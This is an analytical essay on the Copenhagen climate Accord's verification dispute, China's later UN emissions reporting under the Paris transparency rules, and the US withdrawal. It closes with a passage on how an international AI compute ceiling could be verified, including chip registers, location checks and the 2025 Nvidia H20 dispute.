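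Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who was in the room with one of the delegations, blamed China for almost everything. In his account, which the Taipei Times carried, China "wrecked the talks" and arranged for Western leaders to take the blame. He says China's representative insisted on removing even the rich countries' own target of 80%. Merkel demanded to know why rich countries could not mention their own targets, and Brazil's representative also found the Chinese position illogical, but Merkel eventually gave in.

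Lynas and the recording between them give a fairly full list of what disappeared:

| In drafts before the final text | In the Accord | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| World emissions halved by 2050 | No figure | China and India |
| Rich countries' emissions cut by 80% by 2050 | No figure | China, according to Lynas |
| World emissions to peak by 2020 | A peak "as soon as possible" | China, at times with India, according to Lynas |
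| Percentage cuts for industrialised and emerging countries (X and Y) | Blank tables for countries to fill in themselves | China and India |
| A limit of 1.5°C on warming | A matter to consider in a review by 2015 | China, according to Lynas |

The leaders also dropped a clause calling on developing countries to keep their emissions 15–30% below what they would otherwise have been. Only the 2°C limit remained. Bodansky (2010) notes in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* that this was still the first numerical long-term goal the climate talks had produced. But a temperature limit does not specify how much any country may emit, which is probably why it was the easiest number to accept.

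The recording supports Lynas's main point, that China refused the global goal. It gives less support to his claim that China alone was responsible, because the Indian delegate also resisted, and more heatedly. Lynas himself acknowledges that India, and perhaps Saudi Arabia, wanted the 50% goal removed. Still, he was certain that without the Chinese in the room the leaders would have reached a deal that delighted environmentalists. Part of his case is that the United States was ready to raise its offer. But according to the White House transcript of his press conference, Obama said that some countries had wanted a larger American target and that he had preferred to promise only what he could deliver.

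Lynas is also guessing about motives. He thinks China removed the rich countries' target to make Obama look unambitious. An analyst he quotes, who had sat through several of the leaders' meetings, gave a more ordinary motive, that China wanted to avoid pressure to do more in a few years' time. The subtraction above fits the analyst's view, because if the rich countries' target had stayed in the text, anyone who later revived the global goal could have worked out what was left for China. Neither Lynas nor the analyst attributes the weak deal to the refusal of verification.

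### China's defence and the meeting Wen missed

He Yafei replied to Sarkozy that developed countries had produced more than 80% of emissions over two hundred years of industrialisation, and that those who created the problem were responsible for it. This is a good argument for giving developing countries a larger share of what can still be emitted. It is a weaker argument against having a global goal at all, unless China expected the other countries to set the goal first and never agree on the shares. China would have had some reason to expect this, since the draft had a total for 2050 but no agreed rule for dividing it.

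Many accounts also faulted China because Premier Wen Jiabao did not attend in person, which Lynas called an obvious snub. Obama sat opposite He Yafei, who had to ask for breaks to telephone Wen. Obama said he respected the Chinese representative but knew a premier was giving him instructions.

Wen gave his own explanation at a press conference in March 2010. *Chinese PM clarifies what happened in Copenhagen* (Chee, 2010) reports him saying that his side was the one insulted. The Chinese transcript in Dialogue Earth's *Wen comments on Copenhagen* (2010) gives the details. A European leader at the Danish queen's banquet for the leaders on the evening of Thursday 17 December showed Wen a list of countries invited to a small meeting later that night. China was on the list, but nobody had told Wen. The leader of another emerging power also mentioned the meeting. Wen returned to his hotel and confirmed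 that his delegation had received no notice. He had his staff query the conference secretariat, asked his foreign minister to telephone Hillary Clinton, and still sent He Yafei, who began by protesting that he had come uninvited. Wen said in March that he still had no explanation.

It is unclear who was at fault. The two Chinese state journalists who travelled with Wen reported that the Americans had called the meeting, while Chee names the Danish prime minister as the reported convener of the small meetings. Confusion seems at least as likely as a plot, given that China's name was on the list. Wen also pointed out that Obama had not yet arrived in Copenhagen, so Wen could not have been snubbing him that night.

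This explains Wen's absence on Thursday but not on Friday. By Friday afternoon Obama was in the building and the meeting was no secret, yet Wen still sent someone else. Rapp and colleagues write that Wen had taken offence and stayed in his hotel for much of the rest of the conference. Wen said in March that he had hardly rested in 60 hours, had met Obama twice, and had kept mediating when other leaders were about to go home. Both accounts can be true, since he met other leaders but avoided the large meeting.

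Wen's absence certainly slowed the talks. Rasmussen suspended the recorded session for forty minutes so that He Yafei could consult Wen. Rapp and colleagues say the session never resumed, although a White House official said Obama later spent about 45 minutes with the Europeans and others in the same group. It is much less likely that Wen's presence would have saved the 50% goal, because He Yafei was following instructions and Wen was in the evening meeting with Obama when the goal was dropped.

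Obama's part in the loss of the reduction targets is harder to judge. In the recording, he told the leaders that rich countries needed some "sense of mutuality" from China if they were to persuade their voters to pay. He then proposed to set the targets aside and look for a solution outside the large meeting. He also told Sarkozy he would not stay until the next day. Rapp and colleagues call this a stab in the Europeans' back. Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* suggests that the United States was using the Chinese and Indian refusal as an opportunity to move towards the non-binding approach it already preferred.

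A kinder reading is that Obama was trying to save what he could after China and India had refused and the Europeans had nothing left to offer them. According to the White House, the cut for 2050 was still one of the points he was supposed to settle when he left the larger group that evening to see Wen, so he had only postponed the goal. But he then gave it up quickly. The Accord ended up close to the American preference for national pledges, so it is difficult to see the United States as only a victim of Chinese obstruction.

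### No formal adoption

The dispute over verification had ended by the time the conference rejected the Accord. Obama, Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the verification clause in a meeting that ended at about 8:15 on Friday evening. According to *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, the three-page text was ready by 11. The closing plenary started at 3 a.m. on Saturday, and Rasmussen gave up on consensus at 8:03, nearly twelve hours after the five leaders had finished.

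The objections in the plenary were about the Accord's content and how it was made, not about China's right to verify its own emission cuts. Tuvalu's delegate said that the Accord had no scientific basis, offered no international insurance for countries harmed by climate change and did not guarantee Kyoto's survival. He compared the offer of money to a payment for betraying his people. Sudan's delegate called the $100 billion a bribe and said that for Africa, accepting a limit of 2°C would mean signing an "incineration pact". Bolivia's delegate took offence at getting sixty minutes to decide on the lives of millions, and Venezuela's delegate objected to the disrespect shown to sovereign nations. Bodansky reports that the opponents, led by Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua, described the making of the Accord by a small group as a "coup d'état" against the United Nations.

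Because the conference decided by consensus, a handful of countries could block the text. Britain suggested adopting it and recording the objectors' names, but Rasmussen ruled that UN practice did not allow this.

The best case against the Danish chair is that it left the ALBA countries out of the small group that drafted the deal. Rajamani (2010) explains that such groups are normal in the climate talks and draw their legitimacy from being representative. Their members usually come from the established negotiating blocs, which did not include ALBA, a newer left-wing alliance to which Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua belonged. The Danes could have added ALBA but did not, presumably because its members opposed so much of the emerging deal, including carbon markets, that their presence might have prevented an agreement. Rajamani calls this a "calculated but misjudged risk", since the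 same countries could reject the text in the plenary.

But exclusion explains only some of the opposition. Rajamani lists Sudan among the countries in the small group, yet Sudan attacked the Accord more fiercely than anyone else. The American delegate said he was curious how countries that had been in the room understood the text's statement that its parties "have agreed".

The secrecy made matters worse. Khor (2009), in *Copenhagen ends by only "noting" an Accord after much wrangling*, blames the failure to adopt the Accord on the closed leaders' meeting, which many developing countries considered undemocratic. According to Third World Resurgence, Obama and Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, spoke to the media before the full conference had seen the text, and journalists took their remarks to mean a deal was done. Some delegates were furious at being asked to approve something that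 the news had already announced.

The Danes had also lost much of the goodwill they needed. Rajamani describes their leaked draft as out of touch with the negotiations and widely seen as favouring the United States, and their plan to introduce new texts used up a whole day. In their defence, one delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that no head of government could have negotiated from the official drafts. Some developing countries had opposed every attempt to openly set up a smaller group. On the evening of 17 December, the European Union and many others, including several developing countries, asked for one. Sudan and Bolivia questioned it, Venezuela called a non-inclusive approach unacceptable, and the Group of 77 and China wanted any such group to be open to all.

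Bodansky thinks people overstate how much the chairing mattered. He argues that the basic outcome would have been much the same with better Danish chairing and fewer obstructive countries. He is probably right about the treaty and the numbers, but he is less convincing about adoption, which only a handful of countries blocked. A chair who had brought ALBA in earlier, or persuaded Obama to wait before announcing the result, might have faced fewer objections, though nobody can say whether the remaining countries would have dropped theirs.

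Lynas argues instead that China weakened the Accord in private and left its proxies, above all Sudan, to attack it in public. He gives no evidence that China directed anyone. Tuvalu wanted a stronger, binding agreement, the opposite of China's position, and the Latin American objectors had been complaining about closed meetings all week. The Chinese delegate did respond coolly to the Accord in the plenary. After the conference had taken note of it, he questioned what it would mean legally to associate with a text negotiated by a "very small group", although that group had included his own premier. He also opposed using the treaty's machinery to carry out the Accord. But this falls well short of organising the Accord's defeat, and China later wrote to the UN asking to be listed among its supporters.

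The failure to adopt the text did less damage than it seemed to that morning. By October 2010, according to the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, more than 120 countries with over 85% of the world's emissions had associated themselves with the Accord. But the conference still had to make decisions on the new climate fund and the rules for consultations and analysis, and the same countries could object again.

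### What the dispute does explain

Most of the causes of Copenhagen's weak outcome would have existed without the verification dispute. If China had accepted the same expert reviews as the United States on the opening day, the Senate would still have had no climate law to build on, and China would still have refused a legally binding commitment. China and India would still have had the same reason to reject a global goal that capped their emissions. Sudan and the ALBA countries would still have objected to a text drafted in private.

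The dispute and the lack of a treaty also had a common source, a disagreement over whether China would be bound to its goal. China resisted outside checks partly because they would make a voluntary goal look like an obligation, and it resisted a treaty because that would make the goal an actual obligation. The Americans wanted checks and symmetrical legal commitments for much the same reason, to show that China was bound to do its part. Observers may have treated verification as the cause because it was the part of this larger disagreement that journalists could see on the last day, when the two most powerful men at the summit were arguing over it.

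The verification dispute may still have weakened the Accord. Hunter complains that the United States never improved its modest target during the two weeks and instead "drew its line in the sand" over the checking of developing countries. He adds that no other major emitter improved its offer either. When Obama went to see Wen on Friday evening, the larger group wanted him to settle both transparency and the long-term goal of a 50% emissions cut. He dropped the goal and argued over transparency for most of the meeting. The Europeans, who cared most about the numbers, were not in the room. It is reasonable to suspect a trade in which the Americans got their transparency clause and China and India got rid of the 50% goal.

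However, no witness describes an explicit bargain. China and India had already rejected the goal that afternoon, even though Merkel, Sarkozy and Brown all pressed them to accept it, so the United States would have had to offer much more than to stop pressing on verification to get it back. The dispute more likely weakened the outcome by taking up time. Obama was in Copenhagen for less than a day and spent much of it on one sentence, which left the leaders few hours for anything else.

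The dispute most clearly affected whether China would join the Accord at all. If China had refused all wording on transparency, Obama's fallback was an agreement without the four BASIC countries. That agreement might well have kept the 50% goal and the rich countries' 80%, since the governments that had refused them would have been outside it. But it would also have left out the world's largest emitter, and Obama would have had to explain to the Senate why the United States was making promises that China was not.

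## What "consultations and analysis" became

The leaders at Copenhagen promised "clearly defined guidelines" for examining the actions that developing countries paid for themselves, but governments wrote those guidelines over the next four years. At Cancún, Mexico, in December 2010, the full conference turned most of the Accord into formal decisions, after the Mexican chair overruled a lone objection from Bolivia. A year later, at Durban in South Africa, the conference settled what developing countries had to report and how outsiders would examine the reports. In Warsaw in 2013, it added rules for the experts who would examine them.

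### The procedure

A round of consultations and analysis has four steps:

1. The government files a "biennial update report". It contains an emissions inventory no more than four years old, a list of the country's climate actions and their effects, an account of how the country checks those actions itself, and the foreign support it has received or needs.
2. Within six months, a team of experts from a UN roster starts to analyse the report. The experts send the government written questions and draft a summary.
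3. The government comments on the draft, and the experts finish it in consultation with the government. The UN publishes the result.
4. The government presents its report at a public workshop, where other governments ask questions. The UN publishes a record of the session.

The rules call the experts' part "technical analysis" and the workshop a "facilitative sharing of views". Barack Obama had made China and its partners drop the word "technical" in Copenhagen, but it returned within two years. Developed countries accepted a parallel process called "international assessment and review", which used two of the three words that China's group had refused for itself.

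The experts identify which of the required items the report contains, analyse whether the information is clear and the inventory methods follow the UN's guidelines, and work out with the government what training or help it needs. They may not discuss whether a country's actions are appropriate. They can point out that a government has not explained its coal figures, but they cannot call its target too weak or rule that the government has missed it. They still have no right to see the company returns behind a national total.

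At Cancún, governments agreed that the process would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Chinese negotiators had said they could accept international consultations on almost exactly these conditions.

### China's first report

The first update reports were due in December 2014. China filed its own on 12 January 2017, according to the UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China* (2018). China explained that the money to prepare it had arrived only in 2015, from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that helps developing countries meet their treaty duties. The grant was $900,000, which China could easily have paid itself. But the rules tied developing countries' reporting to the support they received, so late funding could excuse the delay.

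China reported emissions of 11.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2012, before subtracting the 0.6 billion tonnes that its forests and land absorbed. Energy accounted for 78.5% of the total. China put the uncertainty of the whole inventory at 5.4%.

Six experts, from Antigua and Barbuda, Georgia, Greece, Malaysia, New Zealand and South Africa, analysed the report in Bonn during a week in May 2017. They found it "mostly consistent" with the guidelines, but several of the gaps they listed made the figures hard to check:

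- China gave only aggregate figures for coal, oil and gas use. It told the experts that it had too much energy data to include and would supply more detail in a later report.
- It did not explain where its own emission factors came from, although estimates for coal depend heavily on them.
- The inventories for 1994 and 2005 did not cover the same sources as the one for 2012, and there was nothing for the years between. Readers could not properly compare 2012 with 2005, the base year of China's target.
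- China had calculated its fuel emissions in two ways, from what users consumed and from what the country produced and traded, but had not published the difference.
- It credited some of the same emission cuts to more than one policy. Wind power, for example, counted both by itself and as part of non-fossil energy.

In response to the experts' questions, China disclosed that the two fuel calculations differed by less than 5%, and the experts included this in their public summary. But 5% of China's fuel emissions in 2012 was about 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than France emitted that year. In their summary, the experts did not ask for the exact figure and noted only that including the information would make the report more transparent. They also did not compare China's total with independent estimates or comment on the large revision of its coal statistics two years earlier.

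China also agreed with the experts that it needed help verifying what individual policies had achieved. Under the Accord, China was supposed to verify the actions it took without international support. Its domestic system tracked overall results but could not yet confirm the effect of each policy separately.

The process was slow. The experts sent China their draft in August 2017, China took three months to comment, and the experts finished in March 2018. By the time other governments questioned China at a workshop in Katowice, Poland, on 3 December 2018, almost two years had passed since it filed the report, and the data were six years old.

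### What changed in the next report

China filed its second report on 25 June 2019, with an inventory for 2014. The experts pointed out in the UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020) that this was older than the four-year limit allowed. China blamed another delay in funding and a reorganisation of its ministries in 2018.

The new report filled some of the gaps. China listed the method it had used for each source, added data on forests, and stated that its two fuel calculations differed by less than 5%. When the experts asked why the two calculations differed, China said that one used consumption data and the other production data. Outside researchers had used the same kind of mismatch to detect the missing coal.

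China also recalculated its 2005 emissions with the methods it had used for 2014, which mattered more for checking its target than the other changes did. In the first report, the 2005 total was 7.47 billion tonnes. The growth rates in the second report imply about 8.01 billion, roughly 7% more. For carbon dioxide alone, the 2014 figure is 61% above the new 2005 figure but 72% above the old one.

The correction therefore made China's progress look better. It was still justified if the old inventory had missed sources that the new one included. But outsiders could not fully check it, because China had not published the values of its own emission factors. China told the experts that the rules did not require this and that it was short of staff and money. It gave the same reasons for not recalculating its figures for 1994 and 2012 or reporting every year in between. The experts could only reply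 that the information "could facilitate a better understanding".

China corrected the year that mattered for its target and declined most of the optional work. Outside scrutiny still had some influence on its statisticians. In 2017 slides, China's state climate research centre listed responding to international consultation and analysis among the aims of its work on emissions data (NCSC 2017). By the second report, the National Bureau of Statistics had set up a reporting system for climate data and the inventory team had studied the energy content of the coal that the main industries burned. China had its own reasons for wanting better data, including its planned carbon market, so the UN process deserves only part of the credit.

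### Twenty minutes of questions

The workshop was the part of the procedure closest to what the Americans had wanted, because governments could question China directly, but they had very little time to do so. At the workshop where Mongolia presented its report, ten countries shared two three-hour sessions, an average of 36 minutes each (UNFCCC, 2019). Governments could also send written questions in advance, according to the UNFCCC's notice for the Katowice meeting.

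*Performing accountability* (2021) studies the first four workshops, held in 2016 and 2017 before China's turn. It transcribes the sessions, in which 35 developing countries took part, and sorts the questions by subject. Most were about inventories and reporting systems, fewer were about policies to cut emissions, and only a handful were about foreign support. A typical presentation lasted 15 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of questions. The chair usually collected several questions before the country answered and left no time to follow up, and nobody made recommendations.

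Governments also spent much of the time congratulating one another. The researchers warned that this could become "ritualistic", as critics say has happened in the UN's human rights reviews. In those reviews, states at least make recommendations to one another. The researchers also found that most answers were detailed and that no country seemed to treat a question as improper. China, which had not yet gone through the process itself, was the only developing country that asked questions at all four workshops.

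The polite tone probably helped make the process acceptable. Countries that had objected to any foreign examination of their voluntary actions were now answering questions in public. But a country with something to hide could prepare for one round of questions and then face no more for at least two years.

### From two systems to one

Obama and the new Chinese president, Xi Jinping, prepared the next change in two joint statements. In Beijing in November 2014, they announced their countries' new targets together. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. The statement covered targets rather than checks, but it also changed how the two countries described the old division between rich and poor. They added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of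 common but differentiated responsibilities. This tied the division to countries' circumstances, which can change, while the treaty's lists of countries had hardly changed since 1992.

The US and Chinese presidents addressed verification in Washington in September 2015, when both supported an "enhanced transparency system" for the coming Paris agreement. It would include "reporting and review" of what countries did and of the support they gave or received, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it because of limited capacities. China had now accepted the word "review", which its group had called politically impossible six years earlier. The United States had accepted easier terms for some countries, but based on limited capacity rather than membership of a list.

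Governments used much of this language in Article 13 of the Paris Agreement that December. The article does not use the word "verification", but it requires every country to report its emissions and its progress towards the target it has set itself. Experts review the reports, and other governments then discuss each country's progress. The process must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. This wording repeats the Cancún formula for developing countries almost word for word, but it now protects the United States as well.

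The change addressed two of the possible reasons for China's refusal in 2009. China may have objected on the principle that outsiders should check only treaty duties or things they pay for, and reporting was now a treaty duty that all parties shared. Or it may have feared that checks would turn a voluntary target into an obligation, but the Paris Agreement made the reports compulsory and set no penalty for missing a target. China's acceptance therefore doesn't show which concern mattered more, but it is evidence against the idea that China would refuse foreign review under any terms.

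### The rules of 2018

Governments still had to decide how uniform the single system would be. They did so in December 2018 at Katowice, the conference where China answered questions on its first report. Climate Change News' *China Open to 'Uniform' Climate Rules, Sidestepping Old Allies* (2018) reported that China had shifted from its usual insistence on separate duties for rich and poor countries and was drafting proposals with the European Union. China's special representative was Xie Zhenhua, who had banged the table in Copenhagen.

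Under the new rules, all countries use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines for their greenhouse gas inventories. China and other developing countries had to file their first "biennial transparency report" by the end of 2024 and must file another every two years (ICAT 2021). Reviewers can now recommend corrections where a country has not followed a compulsory rule. A committee can take up the case of a country that fails to report, but it cannot punish the country.

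The flexibility agreed in 2015 remains, and TWN (2018), the news service of a campaign group for developing countries, noted that each developing country decides for itself whether it needs it. A country has to name the limits on its capacity and estimate when it will overcome them. But the reviewers may not question its decision or ask whether it could have managed without the exemption. China used the main exemptions in its first report:

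| Subject | Standard rule | Flexible rule | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inventory year | Two years before the report | Three years | Reported 2021 in a report filed in 2024 |
| Earlier years | Every year since 1990 | The target's base year, and every year from 2020 | Reported 2005, 2020 and 2021 |
| Projections of future emissions | Required | Encouraged | Gave none |
| Review of the first report | Reviewers visit the country | Reviewers may work from a central office | Chose the central review |

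The last exemption is the most relevant to the dispute of 2009. Under the standard rule, foreign experts would have gone to China to question the people who compiled the inventory, though not to inspect power stations. China could avoid the visit by declaring that it needed flexibility, and nobody had the authority to challenge that declaration. China has the world's second-largest economy and could probably host seven visiting experts, so its need for this exemption is harder to believe than its difficulty in producing annual data back to 1990.

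### China under the new system

China filed its first transparency report on 31 December 2024, the last day allowed, according to IEEPA's *China submitted the "First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2025). It filed its fourth and last update report on the same day. A strict two-year cycle starting in 2014 would have produced six update reports by then. The dates listed by Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, show how the delay between emissions and reports has shrunk:

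| Filed | Report | Latest year covered | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | First national communication | 1994 | 10 |
| 2012 | Second national communication | 2005 | 7 |
| 2017 | First update report | 2012 | 5 |
| 2019 | Second update report | 2014 | 5 |
| 2023 | Third update report | 2018 | 5 |
| 2024 | First transparency report | 2021 | 3 |

Seven experts, from Brazil, Cuba, El Salvador, Japan, Norway, Russia and Türkiye, reviewed China's transparency report from 15 to 19 September 2025. They had started sending questions on 20 August and asked more than 80. Some questions were about why China had left out required information, and others were about methods and sources. Gao and colleagues, who work for Chinese state research institutes, concluded that China should explain an omission instead of skipping the item. The reviewers were still preparing their report when Gao and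 colleagues wrote.

In April 2026, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the European Union put written questions to China. China's answers, in the UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), are franker than its public position in 2009 would have suggested, though they don't always give the information requested.

Japan and the European Union both asked why China could not report emissions for 2022. China gave both the same answer, that it had a vast territory, many industries and statistics that were slow to compile. New Zealand and the European Union asked about projections. China replied that it had no official model and would not be ready to include projections in its second report either. Other governments could therefore ask about the exemptions that the reviewers were forbidden to challenge, but they could not make China give them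 up.

Canada asked whether China used atmospheric measurements to check its emissions inventory. China said its inventory team had compared its figures with published atmospheric estimates during internal checks, but found that the estimates fluctuated too much from year to year to rely on. It did use satellite detection of fires to estimate emissions from burning straw. China was therefore using outside methods in its own quality control, but it decided how much weight to give them.

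Japan came close to asking whether a Chinese target was too weak. China had promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and had already passed that figure in 2024, so Japan asked whether it would raise the target. China replied that capacity had reached 1,840 gigawatts by the end of 2025 and that it had no plan to raise the 2030 target, though it had set a higher one for 2035. Readers could see from this exchange that the 2030 target had been too easy, without anyone having to rule on whether it was appropriate.

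At the public session that June, Canada asked about coal. The Chinese government's *Written responses by China* (2026) gave coal's share of primary energy as 53.2% in 2024, down from 72.4% two decades earlier. Because China's total energy use had grown, coal's share could fall even if tonnage rose, so the figure answered the question less directly than it appeared to.

### Did China meet its 2020 target?

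China has reported exceeding its Copenhagen pledge to cut emissions intensity by 40–45%. The cut had reached 38.6% by 2015, according to NCSC, and a summary of *China's Policies and Actions for Addressing Climate Change 2018* gives 46%, already beyond the target. A government white paper in October 2021 put the 2020 figure at 48.4%. By China's official growth figures, output in 2020 was about 3.3 times its 2005 level, so emissions had risen by about 70% even though China had exceeded its target.

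No UN body has confirmed the result, because none has the job of doing so. But outsiders can calculate how wrong the figures would have to be for China to have failed. A cut of 48.4% means that intensity in 2020 was 0.516 of its 2005 level. The least that China promised was a cut of 40%, or a ratio of 0.60:

0.516 ÷ 0.60 = 0.86

China would therefore have missed the bottom of its range, a 40% cut, only if it had understated its 2020 emissions by at least 14% relative to 2005, or overstated economic growth by a little over one percentage point a year. Such a large understatement of emissions is unlikely, because most known errors in the coal data affected both years. Overstated growth is harder to rule out. An understatement of emissions of about 6% would be enough for China to have missed the top of the range, a 45% cut. China very probably cut its intensity by 40%, but an independent checker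 could not be equally sure about 45%.

The UN experts' work helped with only part of this calculation. They encouraged China to explain its emissions, and the corrected base year made the comparison more reliable. Testing China's GDP figures was outside their task, because their instructions covered only what a country reported about its climate policies and emissions.

China has since changed how it measures intensity. Canada asked for details in 2026, and China replied that it now also counted carbon dioxide from fossil fuels used as raw materials, for example in making ammonia and methanol. The wider measure makes a target harder to meet if those industries grow faster than the rest of the economy and easier if they grow more slowly. China listed the added industries but gave no figures for 2005 under the old and new methods. The 50.9% cut for 2021 that Gao and colleagues cite from the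 transparency report may therefore not be directly comparable with the 48.4% for 2020.

The Copenhagen clause led to much better reporting and limited checking. Experts now test whether China's reports are complete, consistent and based on accepted methods, and their questions have brought out facts that China had not published. The experts do not establish whether the underlying coal or GDP figures are true, but neither did the expert reviews of American reports in 2009. By 2025 China had accepted most of the scrutiny that the United States was under in 2009, though it reported less often and avoided the visit. If the United States wanted equal treatment, the clause came close to achieving it after fifteen years. It did less to help outsiders judge independently whether China had kept its promise, because they still depended largely on Chinese statistics.

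### The American withdrawal

The United States, which had fought hardest for the right to question China, asked it no questions in 2026 because it was no longer in the Paris Agreement. It had left once before, in November 2020, and rejoined in February 2021. President Donald Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The UN received formal notice a week later, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, less than five months before China's turn to be questioned.

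On 7 January 2026, Trump also directed his government to withdraw from the 1992 climate treaty. A country leaves that treaty one year after the UN receives its notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. Until it leaves, it must still file a greenhouse gas inventory every year.

The United States filed its first transparency report in December 2024, under Joe Biden's administration, but missed the deadline of 15 April 2025 for its yearly emissions inventory, breaking a series that went back to the 1990s. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency had prepared the inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained it under the country's freedom of information law and published it in May. Neither the treaty nor its expert reviewers could force the government to submit it.

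Freedom of information requests can produce emissions figures only while officials keep compiling them. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end compulsory emissions reporting for most of the roughly 8,000 power stations, factories and other sites in its reporting programme. It uses some of those reports to compile the national inventory, so losing them would make American emissions harder to check from both inside and outside the country.

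## What checking an AI commitment would involve

Suppose the United States and China each promised not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Engineers count that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them, four of which specify a ceiling, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

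To check the promise, a rival would have to find out where the chips are, what they are doing and what the resulting model can do. The model's abilities matter because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As developers find more efficient methods, they can stay under the ceiling and still build a model that would once have needed far more computing.

The height of the ceiling determines how small a hidden site the checker has to find:

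training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, which is typical, it reaches the ceilings after these times:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
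|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 290 days |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations in a month, but a checker could almost ignore the same site if the ceiling were 10²⁷. Newer chips would reach either ceiling sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a government could split one training run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so sites that look harmless separately may need watching.

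### Watching from outside

Governments can do some of this without asking permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, electricity monitoring, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers.

On a satellite image, a data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how quickly that clue disappears as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment |
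|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 chips needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government hides a site, the two researchers think outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

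Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A checker can also estimate the most computing a site could do from its power supply. Economists have similarly used electricity data to question China's growth figures. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, and a checker usually needs the electricity company's cooperation, or a spy, to get the readings.

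Sales and company records help show how many chips might be missing. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. It had located the buildings that housed just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s working together could reach even the higher ceiling in a month.

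A rival learns little about a country's AI secrets from outside monitoring. Satellite images show buildings, and power records may reveal other large electricity users, including military ones. These methods already work for big sites, but none can reliably show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

An insider could report a violation. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes would probably be effective, and governments have long used them in other fields. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch received a combined $83 million. An engineer in China who reported to a foreign body would take a much greater risk, and might disclose much more than the violation.

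### Chip registers and location checks

A checker who cannot find every building can try to track the chips instead. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these companies could register each new AI chip and record where its buyer installed it.

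The millions of chips already in use would be harder to register, because their owners would have to declare them. China also makes its own AI chips, notably Huawei's, so a complete register would require access to Chinese factories. A register would show how many chips were in each place, but it would also reveal who was buying them and how fast each country was adding more.

The register is only useful if the chips stay where it lists them. One way to test this remotely is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

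1. A server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows that the right chip has answered.
3. The server measures the delay and calculates how far away the chip can be.

A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

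The method reveals only a chip's general location, which makes it less intrusive than a visit. Its weakness is that anyone who extracted the chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart work, wrote in its 2026 *Summary* that current chips could not keep their keys safe from a well-resourced attacker. So although the method exists, it is more useful against smugglers than against a government.

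### The Nvidia H20 dispute

A dispute in 2025 showed how location checks look to the country whose chips would be tracked. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, or hidden ways for outsiders to access or control it. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had stopped its sale in April and agreed in mid-July to allow it again.

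The regulator pointed out that American politicians wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence about the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote "kill switches".

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks. The aim was to catch people smuggling chips into countries barred from having them, above all China. But Congress had not passed the bill, and a proposal to add tracking was not evidence that the H20 already had it.

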